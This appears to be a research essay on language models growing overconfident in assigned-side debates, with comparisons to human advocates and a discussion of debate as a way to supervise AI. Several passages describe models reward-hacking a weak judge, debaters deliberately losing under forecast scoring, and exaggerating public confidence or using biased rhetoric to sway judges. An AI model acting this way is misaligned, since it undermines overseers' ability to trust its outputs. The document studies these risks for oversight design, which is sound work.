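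Repeating this test after each round would show where the escalation comes from. If the totals rise for copies that see the speeches as their own but stay level for neutral copies, the leading explanation is that a model's own arguments accumulate. If the totals rise only for copies with a side, the more likely cause is that they interpret new speeches in that side's favor. If the totals don't rise for any fresh copy, something about producing the speeches must matter, perhaps the long instructions to explain why one's side prevails, which the copies would not have received.

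Nobody seems to have published this control for debates, although the transcripts already exist and the forecasts would be easy to collect. The result would also indicate which remedy to try. If the model is overconfident because it wrote the speeches, presenting them as someone else's should work. If the assigned side is the cause, asking for the model's estimate outside its debating role should work instead. If neutral copies are just as overconfident, neither remedy will help much, and the estimates will have to be corrected through training or adjusted afterward.

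## Do human advocates do the same?

People who argue an assigned side also come to favor it. In debaters, however, the measured effect is much smaller than the models' overconfidence, and it hardly changes between the start of a debate and the end.

### US college debaters

Prasad and Nguyen compare the models with US college debaters from a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep. The debaters put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The models put theirs at about 73 percent at the start of debates against other models, so they look about eight points more overconfident than the students.

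But an average of 65 is too high only if the students won about half of the debates they were predicting. If stronger teams were more likely to answer, some of the students' confidence was justified. The models' average doesn't have this problem, because Prasad and Nguyen collected both sides' bets in every debate.

The spread of the students' estimates is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, if estimates have an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 35, at least 14 percent of them must be below 50, and in any realistic distribution the share would be larger. A fair number of students therefore expected to lose, whereas all 120 closing bets in the debates between different models were above 50.

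Students at a tournament usually know which team they will face, so a weak team drawn against a strong one has reason to be pessimistic. The models had no such reason when they placed their opening bets, but by the closing round they had read two of the opponent's speeches, which gave them some basis for expecting to lose.

### Debaters at international tournaments

The best human evidence on assigned sides comes from four university debating tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. The organizers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They answered one survey after preparing, just before the first speech, and another about an hour later, after the debate but before the judges announced the result.

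In the surveys, debaters estimated the probability of factual claims that, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one claim was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. Finally, they estimated the chance that the side in favor would win at least half of the debates on the same motion taking place at the same time in other rooms. This question excluded their own debate so that their opinions of their own skill would not affect the answer.

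Debaters could win a cash prize for their answers to the two probability questions. A version of the quadratic rule, a proper scoring rule, determined their chance of winning, so unlike the models, they had a real reason to report what they believed.

Before the tournament started, the people who would later argue for and against a motion had the same factual beliefs on average, but after 15 minutes of preparation their average beliefs differed. The table gives the average answer of debaters in favor minus that of debaters against, with all answers scored so that higher numbers favor the motion.

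| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side, all tournaments (points) | 5.9 | Not measured |
| Confidence in the side, online only (points) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Charity choice (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gap in charity choices became statistically significant only after the debate. Factual beliefs and confidence had shifted before anyone gave a speech, so having a side and preparing to defend it was enough to change them.

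The debate did not clearly widen or narrow any of the gaps. In the online tournaments, the confidence gap was about 7 points before the debate and 8 after. A graph in the paper shows a larger rise, from 6 to 8, because its earlier figure also includes tournaments that were not online. The study could probably have detected the gap in factual beliefs shrinking by half, but not a modest change.

Debaters still listened to each other. At the online tournaments, the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Factual disagreement along political lines also fell during the debate, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest it fell because many people were arguing against their own politics, so the debate reinforced their assigned side rather than their political one.

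Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a smaller gap in factual beliefs than the others (about 4 points, compared with 10), but both groups had a confidence gap of about 6 points. The confidence gap was smaller when the prize was 50 euros instead of 5 (5 points, compared with 9), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The tournament judges knew about the bias. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to predict the confidence gap online, their average guess was 7.7 points, close to the actual 7.2. Many judges are experienced debaters themselves, so knowing about the bias in others apparently doesn't prevent it.

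### Bargainers with the same case file

Researchers have found larger effects in simulated lawsuits. In a series of experiments, two people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and legal fees mounted while they argued. If they failed, they had to accept the $30,560 awarded by a real judge who had read the same material. Before negotiating, both guessed the judge's award, with a reward for a good guess.

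In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran this experiment with 98 business students. Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 higher on average than the defendants they faced, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. Other pairs first read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Their guesses differed by $4,676 on average, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle.

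The instruction also told students that judges' rulings tend to disappoint both sides, which hints at how to adjust the guess. But the hint alone probably wasn't enough. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias had no effect on their guesses or on settlements. The people who were told expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

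Prasad and Nguyen's rebuttal prompt also made the models list weaknesses, yet their bets rose that round. The order may matter, because the students guessed after listing weaknesses, while the models listed weaknesses, argued that they would win, and then bet. Asking the models to consider why the opponent could win, which is closer to the students' task, lowered their final bets only a little.

#### Learning the role after reading

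If people favor their side because they read the file with that side in mind, the bias should be weaker when they read the file before learning which side they are on. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested this by varying when people learned their roles. Some pairs knew their roles before reading the file, while others learned them only after reading it and guessing the award (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

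According to Schwardmann and colleagues' literature review, knowing the role first widened the gap between the two guesses by 0.93 standard deviations. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, and the bias was about half as large. The same review puts their effect on the guesses at 0.39. For judgments of a fair settlement, the effect fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

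The experiment can't quite show that the bias enters during reading, although it is sometimes taken as proof of that. People in the second group guessed before they had a side, so they had nothing to be biased toward. To separate biased reading from biased guessing, researchers would have to assign roles after the reading but before the guesses. The comparison is more useful for settlements, because everyone had a role by the time they negotiated. Babcock and colleagues concluded from it that the bias causes negotiations to fail.

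### Law students and lawyers

According to Spamann's (2024) review of research on bias in legal roles, Eigen and Listokin objected to the bargaining experiments in 2012 because a plaintiff wants the money, while a lawyer or a debater argues on someone else's behalf. Practicing lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their clients, but Eigen and Listokin pointed out that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. If lawyers tend to take cases they think are strong, we would find optimism on both sides even if representing a client didn't change anyone's mind.

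Eigen and Listokin avoided both problems by studying law students in moot court, a simulated appeal in which students argue an assigned side. The students mostly thought the law favored their randomly assigned side. Their situation is closer to the models' than the bargaining experiments were, because the students were advocates and had no claim to money from the other side. However, they judged which side had the better legal case rather than forecasting who would win.

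Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students from 12 US law schools to represent a plaintiff or a defendant. They also write that, according to earlier research, lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and self-serving when they represent a client. The bias therefore isn't limited to people with their own money at stake.

### Why do people convince themselves?

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. Someone who argues for a claim they don't believe may give themselves away, for instance by seeming nervous, while someone who has come to believe it has nothing to hide. In the same year, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning developed for winning arguments. People who have to defend a position look mainly for reasons that support it, then find it convincing because those are the reasons they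 have. On this account, self-persuasion is a by-product and needn't help anyone persuade others.

#### Self-deception as a tool

If people deceive themselves to persuade others, they should become more confident when they expect to persuade someone. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a difficult mental task and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. That half became more confident in private too, by about 6 percentage points in the published version of the experiment. In a study by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), participants who expected to persuade others in writing overestimated their scores more. They also looked for information in ways likely to bring good news, and the added confidence made them more persuasive.

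The main difficulty is showing that self-deception exists *because* it persuades. In the tournaments, judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. Self-serving beliefs can also be expensive. In the 1997 bargaining experiment, pairs who had not listed their weaknesses spent about $27,000 on simulated legal fees, twice as much as the others. This cost is compatible with the theory if self-deception is beneficial on average across many situations, but that is hard to test.

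#### One-sided search

The tournaments offer some direct support for Mercier and Sperber. After preparing, debaters could name, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44 percent of the effect on confidence, but only 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs. In earlier bargaining experiments, reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators had self-serving ideas of a fair outcome and remembered the facts selectively.

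Much of the bias remains unexplained. The estimates also assume that a longer list of arguments makes debaters more confident, but debaters who already like their side may find it easier to think of arguments for it.

The bias also didn't shrink after debaters had heard the other side, but this is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The share of arguments that favored the debater's own side fell only from 57.0 to 54.5 percent, about a third of the way to an even split. If this imbalance explains 44 percent of the confidence gap, the gap should have shrunk by roughly one point, which is too little for the study to detect.

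The two theories are compatible, and the tournaments can't distinguish between them. A debater might search for one-sided arguments because the resulting confidence is useful, or just because the task requires arguments.

### Are models more biased than people?

To compare the averages, we can convert the tournament gaps into average confidence in one's own side, which is 50 percent plus half the gap. Suppose debaters in favor give the motion a 56 percent chance and debaters against give it 50, a gap of 6 points. The debaters against also give their own side 50 percent, so average confidence in one's own side is 53 percent.

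| Group | What they predicted | Average for own side, before or at opening | Average for own side, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US college debaters | Own victory | 65 | Not available |
| International debaters | Their side's success in other rooms | 53 | 54 (online only) |
| Models against different models | Own victory | 73 | 83 |
| Models against copies | Own victory | 64 | 75 |

The question college debaters answered about their starting confidence was the closest in wording to the one models answered, but the students' estimates depended on who was surveyed and whom they faced. The international debaters are a better sample because they were assigned sides at random and paid for accuracy, but their question excluded their own performance. The fairest comparison is with models debating copies of themselves, where skill should cancel out too. Those models' starting confidence was 14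 points too high, compared with about 3 points for the international debaters.

Even this overstates what we know about the effect of having a side. International debaters on both sides estimated the chance that the side in favor would succeed, so a general habit of giving high numbers would have raised their answers equally and left the gap unchanged. Each model instead predicted its own victory, so the same habit would have raised both bets and made both models overestimate their chances, even without any bias toward the assigned side. We therefore can't tell from Prasad and Nguyen's results whether having a side affects models more than people. Asking both models how likely the side in favor is to win would make the comparison much fairer.

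The change during the debate is easier to compare, because any constant habit in reporting confidence cancels out. The debaters' average confidence in their own side rose by about half a point, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.6 to 1.7 points, while the models' average rose by 10 or 11 points. Unlike the models, the debaters had heard every speech before they gave their last answer. They may also have become surer of winning their own debate, which Schwardmann and colleagues didn't ask about. Still, the human results don't support the idea that confidence escalation is normal among debaters.

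The bargaining experiments show that random assignment causes bias and that listing weaknesses can reduce it. They don't help estimate the size of the bias, because a gap of $21,783 in predicted damages can't be converted into a probability of winning, and players could do well or badly without either side "winning".

### What could models share with people?

Language models learn from a great deal of text by human advocates, including speeches, legal briefs and online arguments. These advocates usually sound sure of their case, and a model could learn to produce the same certainty whenever it takes a side, without any motive of its own. This would explain why models bet high, but it less easily explains why their bets rise every round, since human debaters' private confidence barely rises. A model may be imitating how advocates write, which can sound much more confident than they privately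 are.

Training that rewards confident answers could also create something like the pressure that von Hippel and Trivers describe, because confidence persuades the rater. But the benefit they propose doesn't apply to the debates, since a model writing text has no voice or face to reveal its doubts. The opponent and judges never saw most of the bets, so an inflated private bet could help only if the confidence behind it also improved the speeches.

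One-sided search applies more easily to models. The instructions made the models argue for one side, and a model that judges its chances by the arguments it has written will be too optimistic unless it accounts for why it wrote them. People also forget some of the other side's points, but a model has the opponent's earlier speeches word for word in its context, so if it neglects them, the cause must be how it weighs the text.

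Money, grades and reputation can bias people toward their side, and the models had none of these at stake. They also had no record of past debates to learn from. The tournament results suggest that such a record might not help much by itself, since years of practice did not correct debaters' confidence in their side. But debaters normally find out only whether they won, and training could give models more useful feedback by scoring thousands of their own predictions against the results.

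## What does it mean for using debate to supervise AI?

Debate might let a person check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Debaters in that protocol don't estimate their chance of winning, so inflated estimates (which rose from about 73% to 83% in debates between different models) don't undermine it directly. They could cause problems in versions of debate that rely on losing debaters to concede, or that show the judge how confident each side is.

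### How the proposal works

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. When a flaw is too subtle for the rater to notice, a second model could point it out. The rater may not know whether the criticism is fair, so the first model replies, and the exchange continues until the disagreement comes down to something the rater can judge.

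The basic game has five steps:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each model states its answer. Both may give the same one.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and decides which model won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training pushes each model to maximize its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but can follow each step.

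The proposal to supervise AI through debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, models that train by debating copies of themselves should learn that honesty wins. Once trained, they can answer questions without a debate.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The players used no language and couldn't misreport a pixel, so the experiment tests the logic of the game more than debates in words.

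### Where a win estimate could enter

None of the five steps includes a forecast, although a debater has to anticipate what will persuade the judge. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), debaters in training use what they have learned about people to predict how a human would answer a question, while the judging side asks actual people. A debater that predicts badly will tend to lose, so training corrects these predictions. Training doesn't correct the odds a debater would give if asked, because those odds don't affect who wins.

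A debater that estimates a high chance of winning may write more assertively, and the judge may take that tone as a sign that the debater is right. Prasad and Nguyen collected each bet after the speech, so their results don't show whether a high estimate changes how a model argues.

A designer could also show the judge each debater's confidence, but this might give debaters a reason to exaggerate. In Prasad and Nguyen's self-debates with public bets, 20.4 percent of the bets didn't match the private reasons, counting only reasons that contained a number, compared with 17.6 percent in the ordinary self-debates. The difference is small, but only the opponent saw the public bets, and debaters would have more to gain from impressing a judge.

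Irving and colleagues do rely on something like a win estimate to end a debate. A debater resigns when it doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind. They deliberately don't end the debate when the judge feels ready to decide, because a judge who hasn't heard about the passport may feel ready too early. A debater that always expects to win would keep going until it reached the limit.

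Finally, the judge might treat a debater's confidence as evidence that its answer is true. Confidence can still be useful evidence when it is inflated. Suppose every debater reports high confidence, either 80 or 90, and those with the correct answer report 90 in 60 percent of debates, while those with the wrong answer do so in 40 percent. A judge who started at even odds should stay there if both debaters report 90, but if one reports 90 and the other 80, the judge should give the first a 69 percent chance of being right (assuming the two reports vary independently).

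The estimates are useless if debaters report the same numbers whether they are right or wrong. We can't learn whether this happens from Prasad and Nguyen's debates, because the motions had no correct answers.

### Does it matter if debaters overrate themselves?

Confidence escalation may matter little here, because the judge needs the debaters' arguments, not their predictions of who will win. A model that wrongly expects to win can still find mistakes in its opponent's case, and training rewards it for doing so.

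*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some evidence that an opponent helps even when the judge is weak. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. However, the critic could also learn to exploit the judge if the researchers didn't constrain the debaters.

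Some overconfidence might be useful. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind takes risks, because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. A debater that expects to lose might likewise gamble on a misleading argument. An overconfident debater has less reason to do this, but also less reason to look for a subtle argument that might prove important. We don't know which effect is larger.

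The harm is clearer when a protocol depends on concessions. A debater that fails to detect that it is losing won't concede, so the judge must read more replies defending a losing position. The limit on statements caps the number of these replies, but a late misleading one could still confuse a judge who had been right.

Some arguments also depend on debaters stating their confidence honestly. When a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to say how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. If models inflate these numbers too, their opponents will have many points to attack, and the debate may turn into an argument about the numbers. But Prasad and Nguyen measured only models' confidence in winning, which is different from confidence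 in a piece of evidence.

### How judges respond to confident advocates

Recent experiments have measured how debate affects judges' accuracy and confidence. They don't test what happens when judges see the debaters' win estimates, so they offer only indirect evidence about escalation.

#### One advocate or two

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half of whom were skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. In some sessions, the judges read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o over whether a claim about the disease was true. In others, called consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer that was correct half the time. The judges could ask questions in both formats.

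The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions, in which they heard only one advocate. Their confidence was also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy and only slightly worse than their score after debates.

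Judges with mainstream views who started and ended with the wrong answer also became more confident, by 20 points after consultancy, where they heard a single advocate, and by about 10 after debate. The researchers collected confidence ratings from the judges, but the protocol they describe doesn't include ratings from the debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether anyone has built an operational quantum computer. The researchers assigned the debaters' sides and asked the judges how confident they were before and after reading the debate, but reported no confidence ratings from the debaters.

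| Judge and format | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 → 57.6 | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 → 48.8 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 → 79.0 | 86.0 → 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.1 → 81.5 |

People's confidence rose most in consultancy, where they heard only one side, although their accuracy didn't improve. If we read their confidence ratings as probabilities, the average person was overconfident by about 6 points before consultancy and 25 points after it. In the debates, overconfidence fell from 17 points to 10. These figures are rough because the rating scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident".

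The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here than in Rahman and colleagues' study. Only 92 people judged a debate and 80 a consultancy session, so chance could easily explain a nine-point difference in final accuracy. The debate group's accuracy also started below 50 percent, which left more room to improve.

The judges' own confidence did help identify correct verdicts. Judges whose confidence was at least 75 after reading a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for all judges who had read one. A designer could therefore ask judges how confident they are and treat low confidence as a warning that the verdict may be wrong.

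#### AI judges

Using an AI judge would make debate much cheaper, but the results are mixed. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debates, although the drop was not statistically significant. Its confidence also fell slightly, so AI judges don't necessarily become more confident the way people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models already knew many of the answers, which limited how much they could learn from a debate.

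In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it, while another copy of the same model decided whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

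Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs without a gain, judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Such judges might also be easily swayed by a high confidence score, but Elasky and colleagues measured only whether the critic agreed, not how confident it was.

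Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges. If one critique is enough, debates can skip the later rounds in which confidence rises, although the opening estimates would probably still be too high. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals help during training, though, and Irving and colleagues expect harder questions to need longer exchanges.

#### Persuasion without better evidence

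*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a debater argues can sway people. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or using faulty logic.

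Rewriting one side's arguments shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the side with the true answer and the side with the false one equally often, so the shift came from the rewriting, not from which answer was true. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary differences in style probably have a smaller effect.

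A confident tone was not among the four techniques. It might work in the same way, but we can't tell from this experiment. Participants rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale, but the researchers report no ratings from the debaters.

### Should debaters choose their sides?

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose what to argue, so that training wouldn't reward a model for defending an answer it thought was false. But in their experiment, they assigned one player to lie. Assigning a liar makes a good test because if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy.

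Assigned sides guarantee that someone argues against each answer. They also make overconfidence easier to detect, because exactly one debater can win. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic may agree with the solution and both models can win, so two estimates of 80 percent could both be reasonable.

The drawback of assigning sides is that a debater's confidence may come from its role. If sides are assigned by coin flip, the debater defending the false answer may be just as confident as its opponent. A model that chose its own answer might give a more informative estimate of its confidence, because it could choose the answer it considered more likely to be true.

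A model allowed to choose its side might pick the answer the judge wants to hear, as models did in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Choosing could also increase overconfidence, since GPT-4o's opinion of Putin shifted more when it could nominally choose which essay to write. The debates used to study confidence escalation all had assigned sides, so we don't know whether choice would make models' win estimates better or worse.

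#### Arguing against a prior belief

In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debater's belief in its position affects how persuasive it is. The debaters were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The researchers rated each model's persuasiveness with an Elo score, which is also used to rank chess players. When both sides spoke simultaneously, all four models scored higher defending positions they had already given as their own.

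The same pattern appeared when one model argued alone, whether it chose its position or the researchers assigned it. A position that matches the model's prior belief therefore seems to help even when the model doesn't choose it.

But another judge, GPT-5, tended to rate the arguments *against* a model's beliefs as better. It compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which one matched the model's belief. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence and attack the opponent more.

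These results don't necessarily conflict, because Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whole debates, while GPT-5 judged single arguments out of context. A well-written argument can still lose if the judge disagrees with its conclusion, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favored the same answer to a question regardless of who argued for it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared many of the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if their arguments were no better. All the judges were AI models, and the questions had no known answers, so the results don't show that true positions are easier to defend.

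They do suggest that a debater might be most overconfident about winning when it argues against its beliefs, if it judges its chances by the quality of its own speeches. The arguments it writes in that case are polished but persuade the judge less often. This remains a guess, because nobody asked these debaters how likely they thought they were to win.

### What a protocol designer can do

#### Hide the estimates

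The simplest precaution is not to show the judge any win estimates. Researchers can still collect them privately to check for overconfidence.

However, a debater can express the same confidence in its speeches. Prasad and Nguyen's instructions required headings such as "Why We Win", which a designer could easily leave out. Another model could rewrite the speeches in a neutral tone, but it might weaken a good argument or remove a doubt that the judge should know about. Debaters' confidence in individual pieces of evidence should probably stay visible so that the opponent can challenge it. Hiding win estimates also discards whatever information they contain.

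#### Reward concessions

Allowing debaters to concede isn't enough if only winning is rewarded. Even a debater that correctly puts its chance of winning at 1 percent does better by continuing, unless continuing is penalized. The designer therefore has to give debaters a better score for conceding than for losing.

Suppose the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets none, but a debater that concedes gets 20 and its opponent gets 80. A well-calibrated debater should concede when its chance of winning falls below 20 percent. A debater that overestimates its chance of winning by 25 percentage points will never concede, because its estimate never drops below 25 percent.

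Raising the reward for conceding to 40 points would make this debater concede when its true chance of winning was below 15 percent. But a well-calibrated debater would then concede whenever its chance was below 40 percent, and models vary too much in their overconfidence for one reward to suit them all. Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem with rewarding debaters for admitting that they don't know the answer. Such an admission might become the best response to every question, so they would reward it only if the debater could justify it.

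A concession also doesn't prove that the debater was wrong. It may have the right answer and expect the judge to reject it.

#### Train the estimates

During training, a designer could use a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule, to score debaters' estimates of their chances of winning. More accurate estimates would make it easier for debaters to concede at the right time.

The estimates would then predict the judge's verdict, including the judge's mistakes. If a judge likes jargon, a debater should raise its estimate of its chance of winning after using some. In Carro and colleagues' debates with alternating speeches, the AI judge strongly favored the second speaker in nearly every matchup, so a well-calibrated second speaker should have been more confident of winning, whichever answer was better. The judge therefore shouldn't treat such an estimate as independent evidence of the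 truth.

Scoring forecasts can also give debaters a reason to lose on purpose. Suppose a debater gets 50 points for a win and can lose up to 100 for a bad forecast. A debater with a 40 percent chance of winning can expect 20 points from the debate, but it loses an average of 24 on its forecast even if it honestly says 40 percent. It would do better to argue badly, predict certain defeat and finish with zero. Losing on purpose never improves a debater's expected score if a win is worth at least as many points as the largest forecasting penalty.

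Another option is to have a separate copy of the model make the forecasts, so that the debater's reward depends only on the verdict. This removes the incentive to lose, but the debater may remain as overconfident as before. To concede at the right time, it would have to receive the other copy's forecast and act on it.

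## Does the same inflation appear in group deliberation and in solo work?

In most systems that combine several language models, the models look for a joint answer rather than argue opposite sides. In other systems, a single model works through a long task alone. Models are often highly confident in both settings, but it is uncommon for their confidence to rise steadily against the evidence. In a group, rising confidence can be justified.

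### When confidence should rise

A debater has to keep estimating its assigned side's chances of winning. In multi-agent debate, each model instead reports how likely its current answer is to be correct, and it can drop that answer if its confidence falls.

This freedom changes how a well-calibrated agent's confidence should behave. Suppose an agent answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with 60 percent confidence. After the discussion, it is equally likely to put the probability of "yes" at 90 percent or at 30 percent. These average 60 percent, as the martingale property requires. But at 30 percent the agent would switch to "no" and report 70 percent confidence. Its reported confidence therefore rises to either 90 or 70 percent, an average of 80, and its accuracy also rises from 60 to 80 percent.

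A group's confidence can rise predictably without error, provided that its accuracy rises as much. A similar rise in debaters' average win estimates would be a mistake, because debaters can't switch to the side they now expect to win.

In *CRAwDAD*, confidence and accuracy rose together. Two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, worked on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, and the other checked its reasoning and either agreed or objected. After an objection, the first model could revise or defend its answer, and the second then had the last word. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2 to 89.4 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0 to 87.5 percent, so at least part of the added confidence was justified. The starting level of confidence is harder to interpret because the prompt told the first speaker to be confident.

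Models that the other side persuaded often became considerably more confident in their new answer than they had been in the old one. Models that defended their answer without losing confidence were not necessarily stubborn, since weak criticism is no reason to lose confidence. A model that found the criticism convincing would usually have changed its answer, so the defenders were mostly models that had found the criticism weak.

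Much of the rise came from questions on which the models agreed immediately. On those questions, the second model was very confident even if the first had not been. Agreement justifies some extra confidence. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. But the second model had read the first one's answer before giving its own, so its agreement was weaker evidence than independent agreement would have been.

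Agents also change their answers without discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and followed up on those where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answer, the copies changed 37 percent of their answers. When a copy kept its answer in this test, it switched to another copy's answer 29 percent of the time in a parallel test that showed it what the others had chosen. The share of answers that changed without any outside information ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

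Reading the other copies' full reasoning made individual answers somewhat more accurate on the disputed questions, but the majority vote over all the questions was right 77.35 percent of the time whether the copies read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone. To learn how discussion affects confidence, we therefore need to compare it with reconsidering alone.

### How inflated confidence can spoil a vote

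Some groups use confidence to decide between answers. Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each vote counts in proportion to the agent's confidence. If three agents give the right answer with 60 percent confidence each, and two give the wrong answer with 95 percent each, the wrong answer wins by 190 to 180 even though most of the agents were right.

The vote fails because the two confident agents are overconfident. If all five confidence scores were well calibrated and the agents erred independently, those two would be right in about 99 percent of such splits, so the weighting itself isn't unreasonable.

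Inflation does no harm here if it is the same for everyone. If all five agents reported 95 percent, the right answer would win by 285 to 190, just as in an ordinary majority vote. If the two wrong agents had reported 55 percent, they would have lost by 180 to 110. The vote depends on whether agents with the right answer report more confidence than agents with the wrong one.

In small models, confidence scores hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of one model answer hard math and multiple-choice questions over three rounds. They tested three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Before the copies had exchanged anything, 78.5 to 95.6 percent of the confidence scores, depending on the model, were already at the maximum of 100. Copies with the right answer were on average only 1.6 to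 4.6 points more confident than copies with the wrong one.

Scores this high have almost no room to rise, so they can't show escalation. We can still compare copies that debated with copies that reconsidered alone, and the table gives the confidence of both groups in the third round. The "gap" is the average confidence of copies with the right answer minus that of copies with the wrong one.

| Model and questions | Confidence, debate | Confidence, alone | Gap, debate | Gap, alone |
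|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, math | 97.9 | 97.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3, math | 98.1 | 97.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1, math | 89.3 | 88.1 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 95.1 | 93.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3, multiple choice | 98.9 | 98.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 84.7 | 85.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

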